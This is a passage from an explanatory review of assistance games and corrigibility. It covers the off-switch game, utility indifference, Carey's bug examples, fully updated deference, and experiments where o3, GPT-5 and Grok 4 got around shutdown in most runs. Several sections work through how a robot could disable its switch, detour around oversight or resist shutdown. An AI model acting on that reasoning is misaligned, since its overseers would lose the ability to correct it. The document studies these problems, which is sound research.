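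R runs 100 of these simulations per move in training and 20 in the evaluations, then favours the actions it tried most often. After each batch of games, the network trains on the search's choices, the rewards R and H collected, H's actions and the true design, which the experimenters know.

On unseen houses, with a simulated H who imitates real players, the assistants performed as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | H's building actions | Share of house built by R |
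|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, R built 27.3% of the house with or without the search. The search seems to matter because it gives the network better moves to learn from. A version whose network had no memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, as expected if R has to infer the design from H's past actions.

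### Choosing a human to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an experienced player as assistant, and compared eight models of H. The two models that simply maximised reward built much faster than real people. After five minutes alone, they had finished 96% and 97% of a house, while people had finished 42%. A model trained to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well but had finished only 17%, apparently because small errors accumulated. The best compromise used the imitation model to guide a search for high-reward actions, and finished 44%.

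The assistants trained with reward-maximising humans were the worst at helping the other simulated humans, and those trained with the compromise models were the best. This is evidence that the human model affects the help R gives as well as what R infers. It also suggests that a small amount of human data can be very useful when combined with planning.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training imitated how companies build language-model assistants. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict H's next action, much like a code autocomplete tool. The other started from that network and learned to copy the expert human assistant in the recordings. With the compromise model as H, the first saved her about five actions out of 245 and the second about four. AssistanceZero saved 66 and built 26% of the house. The copying assistant had only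 nine recorded sessions to learn from, so a richer dataset might have narrowed the gap. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they say is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

The test with real people had 16 participants. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They weren't told which assistant was which. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest. This is the best evidence so far that solving an assistance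 game can produce an assistant people find useful, although the game gave every participant a precise goal and displayed it on the screen.

### Learning by repeated play

AssistanceZero has no guarantee on how far it falls short of the best possible pair. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a simpler game that H and R play T times. In each round H sees θ and acts, R sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. They start with no agreed meaning for H's actions, so they have to work one out while using those actions to earn reward.

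The measure of success is assistance regret:

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward H and R earned)

With α = 1, this compares the players with the best pair anyone could have chosen after seeing every θ. The theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 506, and players who earned 480 have a regret of 26.

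Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for H and R whose regret over T rounds grows at most like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game. The average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If H and R agree on a code beforehand, H can spell out a new policy for R in a string of actions, and R doesn't have to find it by trial and error. Regret then grows only like T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. Whether players can reach this faster rate without a code is an open question.

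So "optimal" in the title doesn't mean that H and R end up playing the best pair. In the long run they are sure of about 63% of its reward, though they may do better. The figure comes from the difficulty of choosing what each signal should mean. Suppose H has two gestures and R can bring one of three trays:

- Tray A has apples, bananas and cherries.
- Tray B has dates, eggs and figs.
- Tray C has apples, bananas, dates and eggs.

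H is equally likely to want any of the six foods, and R has to assign a tray to each gesture. If R chooses the fullest tray first, it chooses C, and then A or B adds only one more food. H then gets the food she wants five times in six, whereas she would always get it if R chose A and B.

Choosing the tray that adds the most value at each step limits how far the result can fall short of the best selection, because each new tray adds less as the selection grows. With k gestures, each step closes at least 1/k of the gap in value between the current selection and the best one. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best selection's value. This is always below 1/e, so the chosen trays achieve more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. The 2026 algorithm is more elaborate because it has to handle preferences it hasn't seen yet, but it reaches the same fraction.

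Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, because such an algorithm would solve hard versions of the tray problem. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. This limit applies to the worst case. With three trays anyone can check all the pairs, and many real problems may be easier than the worst one.

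The division of labour between the players is less realistic. H runs an algorithm that plans for both of them, follows her half of the plan and rarely changes her policy. R keeps a separate record for each of H's actions, learns from the rewards which reply works best and adapts when her policy changes. R's part would be simple to build, but a person in H's role would have to carry out a sophisticated optimisation, and there is no evidence that people do anything like it.

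The guarantee also requires a sequence of θs that doesn't react to play. Suppose H can want coffee, tea or cocoa and has only two gestures. In hindsight, the best pair of policies would have ignored the least common drink and been right at least two thirds of the time. But suppose an adversary chooses each round's drink, knowing how H and R are likely to play. Each gesture can lead R to at most one drink with a probability above one half. With three drinks and two gestures, there is always a drink that neither gesture makes more than 50% likely, and the adversary picks it. The players then succeed at most half the time, so their regret at α = 1 grows by at least 1/6 per round.

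In this example, 63% of the benchmark is 0.42 per round, which the players might still reach. But when the same argument is applied to five drinks and four gestures, 63% of the benchmark is 0.63 × 4/5, or about 0.506, and the players can get at most 0.5. So even the weaker guarantee fails when preferences can react to play. The theorem doesn't cover a person whose tastes shift with what R serves, although she is unlikely to be as hostile as the adversary in the proof.

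### Asking or acting

People can ask language-model assistants for almost anything, which raises a different difficulty. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) points out that CIRL needs a list of goals in advance, while goals can emerge or change during a conversation. Classical POMDP solvers don't apply when θ is an open-ended description in ordinary language. The principle behind R's decision to wait in the kitchen is still usable: information is worth having only if it improves what R does next.

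Suppose H asks for a hot drink, and R thinks there is a 60% chance that she means coffee and a 40% chance that she means tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If R makes coffee at once, its expected reward is 0.6. If it asks first, its expected reward is 1 minus the penalty for bothering her, so it should ask if that penalty is below 0.4. If it were 95% sure, it should ask only if the penalty were below 0.05.

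Many systems instead ask the question that most reduces their uncertainty, which can lead them to ask about things that don't matter. If H owns eight mugs and R has no idea which she would pick, asking about the mug yields three bits of information, while asking about the drink yields only 0.97. But if H doesn't care which mug she gets, the answer about the mug doesn't help R.

The calculation changes again if H can correct R afterwards. Suppose a question reduces the payoff by c, and a wrong drink that R then has to replace reduces it by k. Acting at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4(1 − k), or 1 − 0.4k, and asking is worth 1 − c. R should ask only if k is more than 2.5 times c. This condition is probably false for a cup of coffee and true for deleting files.

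Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison with a language model:

1. The model proposes several things the user might mean, five in the question-answering test, and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as R's belief.
2. It drafts possible questions, imagines how the user would answer each one under each hypothesis, revises its belief and estimates how good its next action would then be.
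3. It subtracts the cost of the question and the answer, and asks only if the result beats acting now. Where the user can correct it, the value of acting now includes what R would learn from a correction.

The method looks only one exchange ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when a second one follows it. The belief is also only loosely Bayesian, because it depends on a language model's judgments of consistency.

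In the first test, the assistant had to answer ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and judged the answers. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495 out of 1. A standard prompting method that lets the model reason before each step scored 0.541 and asked 3.8 questions on average. REVOIR scored 0.537 with 1.9 questions, and up to 0.553 when it could ask more. The version aimed at reducing uncertainty asked 5.3 questions to reach 0.540. REVOIR's main advantage here was therefore that it asked the user fewer questions, though it processed four to eight times as much text as the standard method, an increase the researchers treat as negligible.

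When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions. Its total of questions and corrections fell at every word limit except the strictest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The other methods needed more exchanges than they did without corrections.

The second test used simulated household cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

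More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at deciding when to ask. With the standard prompting method, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort rose above the low setting. It seems to have used the extra effort to improve its answer to one reading of the question. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.4 models typically settled on a task after one to three turns, when they had barely reduced their uncertainty. Qwen3.5 models took six to eight turns and learned more. But in one set of tasks, the larger Qwen3.5 model was confidently wrong 17.9% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a smaller one, so a rule that ends the questions once the model is confident can end them too early.

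An assistant can also hedge by answering several readings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this without prompting, listing the Santas from four versions of the film, and beat every method that asked questions. The judge didn't penalise length, so this result is weak evidence of what a user in a hurry would prefer. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models to guess, hedge or ask according to numerical penalties for each.

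Unlike the Minecraft assistant, REVOIR has only helped simulated users. People took part only as annotators, who read finished conversations to check the simulated user and the judge. They agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer would have satisfied them in 72 of 89 cases, and with the judge on which of two answers was better in 41 of the 57 cases where they had a preference. They would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, although six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant that acts first and relies on correction needs users who notice such mistakes, and real users may notice fewer of them than the simulated user does.

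## Checking whether the robot accepts being switched off

An assistant that acts first and takes correction afterwards is safe only if it lets people correct it. The bluntest correction is to switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist this because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that is unsure what H wants has a reason not to disable its off switch.

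### The off-switch game

R is considering one action, which is worth U to H. H knows U but can't write down her whole utility function, and R has only a belief about U. R moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** R carries out the action without giving H a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch first. The payoff is U.
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
- **Wait.** R tells H what it plans to do. She either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

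Both players receive the same payoff. The first option covers every way of bypassing H, so in this model a robot that books a hotel without asking makes the same choice as one that cuts the wire to its own switch.

R's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that H lets R go ahead when the action is worth U. A rational H lets it go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Theorem 1 of the paper is that Δ is then never negative. To prove it, compare the options for each possible U:

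1. If U is positive, H lets R go ahead. Waiting pays U, which is as good as acting and better than switching off.
2. If U is negative, H switches R off. Waiting pays 0, which is as good as R switching itself off and better than acting.
3. If U is 0, all three options pay 0.

Waiting is never worse than either alternative for any U, so it can't be worse on average. If R thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average than both alternatives, so Δ is positive.

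Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If R waits, H allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which yields 7 on average. So Δ is 7 − 1 = 6, the expected loss that H prevents.

R gains from waiting only because H's decision depends on U. If the switch tripped at random half the time, R would expect 0.5 from waiting and 1 from acting, so it would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that when a person presses the switch, R learns that the action was bad for H, whereas it learns nothing from a lightning strike.

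### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose H makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

Acting still yields 1, so R waits as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. That is a lot of tolerance, but it shrinks quickly as R becomes more confident that the action is good:

| R's probability that the action is good | Acting yields | Waiting yields | R waits while e is below |
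|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

The last row shows the traditional robot, which treats its objective as certain. It has no reason to disable the switch if H is perfectly rational, but any chance that H will make a mistake gives it a reason.

R also stops trusting a "no" at the threshold of 6/13. When H says no, she has either wrongly stopped a good action, which contributes 7e to the expected value of going ahead, or rightly stopped a bad one, which contributes −6(1 − e). The sum is negative when e is below 6/13, so R is better off being stopped, but above that R would rather ignore her. R therefore leaves the decision to H only when it would have followed her answer anyway.

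The standard theorem on the value of information says that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem applies to someone who can still choose freely after hearing the answer, and a robot that defers gives up that choice. In one of his examples, R is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking Alice first yields 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable. If she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, R books without asking.

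Neth also questions two assumptions about R. Theorem 1 requires R to maximise expected utility, but a robot designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. The value-of-information argument also requires R to be certain that it will update exactly by Bayes' rule, but exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general. These objections matter to anyone who wants a guarantee that R will accept being switched off, though they don't show that R will usually resist.

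### Which mistakes matter

People don't usually make both kinds of mistake equally often. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, solve the game for any belief and any pattern of errors. They show that R's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, and H's error rate in each case. Write e₊ for the probability that she stops a good action and e₋ for the probability that she allows a bad one. Then

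- acting yields pG − (1 − p)L
- waiting yields p(1 − e₊)G − (1 − p)e₋L

The main theorem, as printed, uses the probability that H is right about a bad action where it should use e₋, but the proof correctly uses e₋.

In the example, waiting yields 7(1 − e₊) − 6e₋. If H always stops bad actions, R prefers to wait as long as she stops fewer than six in seven good ones. If she approves everything, waiting yields 1, the same as acting, so R has no reason to disable the switch or to preserve it. A builder who tests R only with people who approve everything will therefore learn little about whether it accepts being stopped.

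Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as a rational person whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes aren't trying to minimise their own utility. The objection is fair as a point about psychology, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because H has only two choices here and the wrong one is always the worst one.

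### A formula for bell-shaped beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It starts from a standard identity for normal distributions:

E[π(U) · U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

Here π′ is the slope of π, meaning how much more likely H is to let R go ahead when the action gets slightly better. To find Δ, subtract the larger of μ and 0. If μ is positive, R's best guess is to act, and the terms in μ leave −μ times the probability that H stops it. If μ is negative, R's best guess is to switch off, and they leave −|μ| times the probability that H tells it to go ahead. Write C for the event that H overrules R's best guess. In both cases

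Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The second term is what R would lose if H overruled it at random. The first is what R gains because H's decisions depend on the value of the action. This gain grows with R's uncertainty and with how closely H's decisions follow that value. If H were more likely to stop better actions, the slope would be negative on average and R would never wait.

Their example of a human who shouldn't be able to overrule the robot is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car should be nearly certain that driving on safely is right, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

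For example, suppose H is noisily rational and lets R go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). As in the supervision POMDP, a larger β means a less reliable person. With μ = 10, β = 10 and σ = 1, the first term is about 0.02 and the second about 2.69, so Δ is −2.67 and the car drives on. If σ is 20 instead, the terms are about 5.6 and 3.5, so Δ is 2.1 and the car should let even this unreliable passenger decide.

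A car has the same reason to ignore an adult passenger if it is wrongly certain of its route or wrongly models her as confused. An error in either R's prior or its model of the human can therefore remove its incentive to wait.

### What deference costs

Making R more uncertain than the evidence warrants can lead it to wait when acting would be better. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 5% chance that it is worth −20, and H errs 20% of the time. Acting yields 8.5 on average and waiting yields 7.4. If a designer programs R to believe the chance of +10 is only 70%, R waits and gets 1.1 less on average than it would by acting.

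Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations where R received a noisy observation of what each customer wanted. Making R more uncertain gave it a stronger incentive to wait, but customers got the most value when R was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when R had more actions to choose from, because uncertainty also makes a robot worse at choosing which action to propose.

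Asking can also take up H's time. In the original example, R should ask a rational H only if asking reduces utility by less than 6. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking reduces utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. They advise designers who want to preserve the off switch not to penalise communication.

Thorstad (2026) argues more generally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the problem have come with large losses in performance. He also thinks that the usual arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown in a catastrophe need further assumptions, such as how much weight a system gives to human welfare. Whether the losses are justified depends partly on those assumptions.

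### Making the robot indifferent instead

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier approach that doesn't rely on H's judgement. The approach involves an agent with an ordinary utility function, Uₙ, which its programmers don't fully trust, and a second function, Uₛ, which rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It should follow Uₛ if they have pressed the button and Uₙ if they haven't.

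The difficulty is setting the reward for shutdown. Suppose the agent expects 10 from carrying on. If shutting down pays 8, the agent will accept some cost to stop people pressing the button. If it pays 12, the agent will accept some cost to get them to press it, and might do something harmful to make them. Utility indifference removes both incentives by adding a correction to Uₛ whenever the button is pressed:

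f(a) = E[Uₙ | not pressed; a] − E[Uₛ | pressed; a]

Here a is the agent's first action. The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent then shuts down when it sees that the button has been pressed, and won't sacrifice any Uₙ to change the probability of a press. It shuts down no matter who pressed the button or why, even if it was a toddler, whereas the off-switch robot obeys only people whose judgement it trusts enough.

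But an indifferent agent also won't sacrifice any utility to keep its switch working, whereas R in the worked example would sacrifice up to 6 units. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to a shutdown command takes even slightly more work, the agent won't do it, however low the result scores under Uₛ, because the correction compensates the agent in advance for whatever it would lose.

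Indifference can also reward the agent for pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[Uₙ | not pressed] is 10. The correction then gives it 10 on tails as well. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", and suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a naive version, which sets the compensation only when the agent reaches the button, can also give the agent a reason to avoid the button.

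Some recent proposals instead put obedience to shutdown above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward. Such a robot would obey a "no" even in the last row of the table above. It would also obey when H was plainly mistaken, which the off-switch game was designed to avoid.

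### Obeying orders or working out what she wants

The off-switch game has only one decision. Over a longer period, R can learn from H's orders, and its estimate may become a better guide to what she wants than her latest order. Milli and colleagues study this with the supervision POMDP, mostly in a simplified version where each round is independent of the last. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers θ from all the orders so far and does what is best under its estimate.

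Suppose H always wants coffee but asks for the wrong drink 12% of the time. An obedient robot makes her the right drink 88% of the time, however many orders it sees. A second robot knows her error rate and infers what she wants from her orders. After five orders for coffee and one for tea, it is more than 99.9% sure that she wants coffee, so it treats the order for tea as a mistake. It eventually makes the right drink almost every time. But if H had changed her mind, the robot would be wrong, because the model assumes that θ never changes.

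Milli and colleagues prove that if R's model is correct, acting on the average of its belief about θ never does worse in expectation than obeying. The two policies are the same only if H is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more R can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer R takes to learn from her. In the long run, R follows her orders only when they are the best ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this disobedience is desirable or a flaw. The same reasoning leads to the problem of fully updated deference, in which a robot with nothing left to learn has no reason to defer.

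How obedient R is at the start depends on how it infers θ. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes H's orders most probable. If H is noisily rational and the designer limits how large θ can be, this robot follows her first order as long as some θ in Θ would make that order best. The theoretically optimal robot may disobey even the first order because of its prior. Having the wrong β can also change how the optimal robot acts, but not how the maximum-likelihood robot does.

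Both can go wrong if Θ leaves out something H cares about. Suppose R thinks H cares only about taste and price, and she orders a worse-tasting, more expensive decaf because she wants to sleep. No θ in Θ explains the order, so R treats it as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeys. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned to do better than a robot that always obeys.

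Milli and colleagues use this to build a test. R obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether the θ it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If its choice often differs from the order, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. A builder can copy the test with little effort, but it relies on a property of maximum-likelihood inference that the optimal robot lacks.

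### Trying it on a machine

Benavoli and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty with software that learns preferences. In each of 1,000 simulations, R saw 30 noisy comparisons from H and then chose between a new option, the status quo and letting her decide. When R kept only a best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network does, it never deferred. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions even though two of them used rough approximations. This suggests that a builder needs some measure of R's uncertainty but not an exact one. The simulated H erred in the way R expected, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when R is wrong about how she errs.

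Researchers have also tested whether language models allow shutdown, although nobody built these models to solve an assistance game. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

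The initial instructions gave the models a task and no reason to think the user would rather they stopped, so some of the resistance may have come from confusion about what the user wanted. But Benavoli and colleagues point to another of Schlatter's findings that is harder to explain by confusion. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt.

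The theory suggests a more demanding test than a single shutdown request. A builder can vary how confident the system is in its plan and how often its overseer makes mistakes, then see when it stops waiting for her decision. The hardest cases occur when the system is confident and has seen her make mistakes. The one-human game also leaves out some situations that matter in practice. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends it to several agents and finds that suitable beliefs can make them accept correction in particular cases. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.

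## Finding where acceptance of correction breaks down

The off-switch theorem covers a single decision. It assumes that R's beliefs allow for the truth, that H judges the action correctly, and that asking her has no downside. Each assumption can fail on its own, and some failures are much worse than others.

### A sign error the robot doesn't suspect

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey studies a robot, R, with a bug in its reward function. R chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. H knows θ and recommends one of the plans before R chooses.

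With probability 0.9, the programmers have given R the correct reward function. With probability 0.1, they have made a sign error, and R believes that the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ. R gives no weight to the possibility that they made a mistake. A faulty R therefore values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever H recommends. If she always recommends the right plan, the outcomes are:

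| R's reward function | θ | Probability | R takes | Worth to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky plan | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe plan | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky plan | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky plan | −50 |

The average is −1.05. No other policy helps H much, because the last row alone lowers the average by 2.5 and the other rows can raise it by at most 1.9, so she would do better not to use the robot.

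Now suppose H can tell R to switch off after it has started the risky plan but before the damage is done, and that switching off has a payoff of 0. A faulty R carries on, because it can only learn about θ from her instruction, and it calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 for either value of θ.

Carey's next robot has a hard-coded rule that makes it shut down when told. H can then recommend the safe plan every time and switch R off if it starts on the risky one. A working robot scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. But this safeguard fails if R can find a route that avoids the point where H can stop it. A faulty R assumes H is wrong less than 1% of the time, but it still takes that route to avoid even a small risk of an unwanted shutdown, and the average becomes negative again.

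Carey tries several ways of removing the incentive to take the detour:

- Pay R a large reward for switching off. A working robot then switches off too, so the game is worth 0.
- Pay R what it would expect to earn from carrying on once it has reached the button. If the detour costs R slightly more than the direct route, it lets H stop it, and the value of 0.9 returns. If the detour gains it something, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour.
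- Pay R exactly what it would earn by avoiding shutdown. R is then indifferent, so the theory doesn't determine what it does. A tie-breaking rule in favour of H would make R defer to her whenever its choice affected the chance of shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

He leaves the problem unsolved. He also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, where R obeys for a while and checks whether its model predicts H's orders. Suppose a bug makes R treat regular coffee and decaf as the same action, so it makes regular for either order. H orders decaf every night. R records each order as coffee, predicts it perfectly and passes the test, then keeps making her regular coffee. If R confused switching off with some other action in the same way, it could pass the test and then ignore the off switch permanently.

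The 10% chance of a sign error is an assumption. With the same payoffs and no shutdown button, the game has a positive value if that chance is below about 6%. But a larger possible loss would make even a rare bug unacceptable, so this is a weak defence.

A better defence is to let R be uncertain about its reward function. Suppose a faulty R assigns 1% probability to the reward function without the sign error, and expects H to recommend the wrong plan 0.5% of the time. If H recommends the safe plan, R's probability that the risky plan would be a disaster rises to one half. Its estimate of the risky plan's value falls to about −11, so it takes the safe plan. A very small doubt is enough because H would be very unlikely to recommend the safe plan if the faulty reward function were right.

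This defence works only for errors that the designer has allowed for in R's beliefs. Carey argues that R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. R should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. His games suggest that the incentives are harder to get right than the override.

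*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the broader objection that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and that building one is an open problem. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system with that goal accepts changes to it.

### Fully updated deference

R can also stop deferring without any bug, because it has learned a lot. Suppose H makes the wrong choice 5% of the time about the earlier action, which is worth either +10 or −20. When R's probability that the action is good is 0.7, acting has an expected value of 1 and waiting has one of 7 − 13 × 0.05, or 6.35, so R waits. At 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1 × 0.05, or about 9.4, so R acts without asking, although H is just as reliable.

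A single earlier approval from H can be enough to make R stop waiting. With this error rate, R stops waiting once its probability that the action is good passes about 0.974. If R starts at 0.7 and H has approved the same action once before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises the probability to 0.978.

If R's belief is accurate, H benefits when R acts without waiting for her. Out of 100 such actions, 99 are good. If R waited, H would wrongly stop about five of the good ones and lose 49.5, while her chance of catching the bad one would save her only 19. Acting earns 970 in total, and waiting earns 939.5. But if R is overconfident and only 60 of the 100 actions are good, acting loses 200, while waiting would have earned 530. R still acts without waiting, because its belief is the same in both cases.

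If H objects before R has finished, her objection still counts as evidence. R's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.84, which isn't enough to stop it, since going ahead is still worth 5.2 on average. If she objects again, and her mistakes are independent, the probability falls to 0.22 and R stops. But if R had started with a probability of exactly 1, no number of objections would lower it.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital entry presenting an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this reasoning to shutdown. Suppose R has two theories left about what people want. Optimising for the right one achieves 100, optimising for the wrong one achieves 0, and a compromise achieves 50 under either. People working without R would achieve 60. If these were the only options, R would let people switch it off, since 60 is better than 50.

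But R could also avoid being switched off, watch people until it knew which theory was right, and then achieve 100. Because R can predict that it will learn more, it has a reason to resist now, before it has done so.

Arbital points out that trying to fix this by making R believe it can never find out which theory is right would also remove its reason to defer. R expects people to achieve 60 only because it thinks they act on the right theory, and if they do, it can learn the theory by watching them. If R can learn nothing from their behaviour, it averages over the two theories and acts like a robot with a fixed objective. It would also resist having its prior edited, for the same reason that such a robot resists having its objective edited. Arbital suggests that R may need to believe that its own reasoning will go wrong however much evidence it takes into account, but nobody had worked out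 how to give R such a belief.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that R could become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior ruled out the true one, and that a designer should use a broad prior. He also pointed out that staying on to watch people is an action, so R should ask permission for that too unless it is sure that watching is harmless.

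In the example, a person who knew that R would end up achieving 100 would have no reason to switch it off. If she tries to anyway, that is evidence that both of R's theories are wrong. A robot whose prior allows for this possibility can learn from her attempt, but one whose prior rules it out has to treat the attempt as a mistake.

Yudkowsky answered that R can stop exploring before it is certain, once it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence. He thinks that for any learning rule people know how to write down, R's average objective at that point will be far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that people could safely leave in charge, which isn't the same as one that lets them correct it.

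Russell also argued that small errors needn't matter. If R's final objective is only 0.1% off, meaning that people get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they will probably still do much better than they would without help. That is true, but the 0.1% measures how much utility people lose. A tiny error in R's model can still have large consequences, as when a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor sent R through the wrong room.

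Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether R could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. The arithmetic above supports this, since confidence alone only makes R slower to accept correction, but a prior that excludes the truth can make correction impossible.

Doubt about the human model can help in the same way as doubt about the objective. Suppose R is 99% sure that an action is good and certain that H answers at random. R ignores all her objections because they carry no information. A second robot is just as sure about the action, but it thinks there is a 10% chance that H is wrong only 5% of the time and otherwise assumes she answers at random. If she says no ten times in a row, its probability that she is reliable rises from 10% to about 41%, and its probability that the action is good falls from 99% to about 59%. The robot stops because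 going ahead now has a negative expected value.

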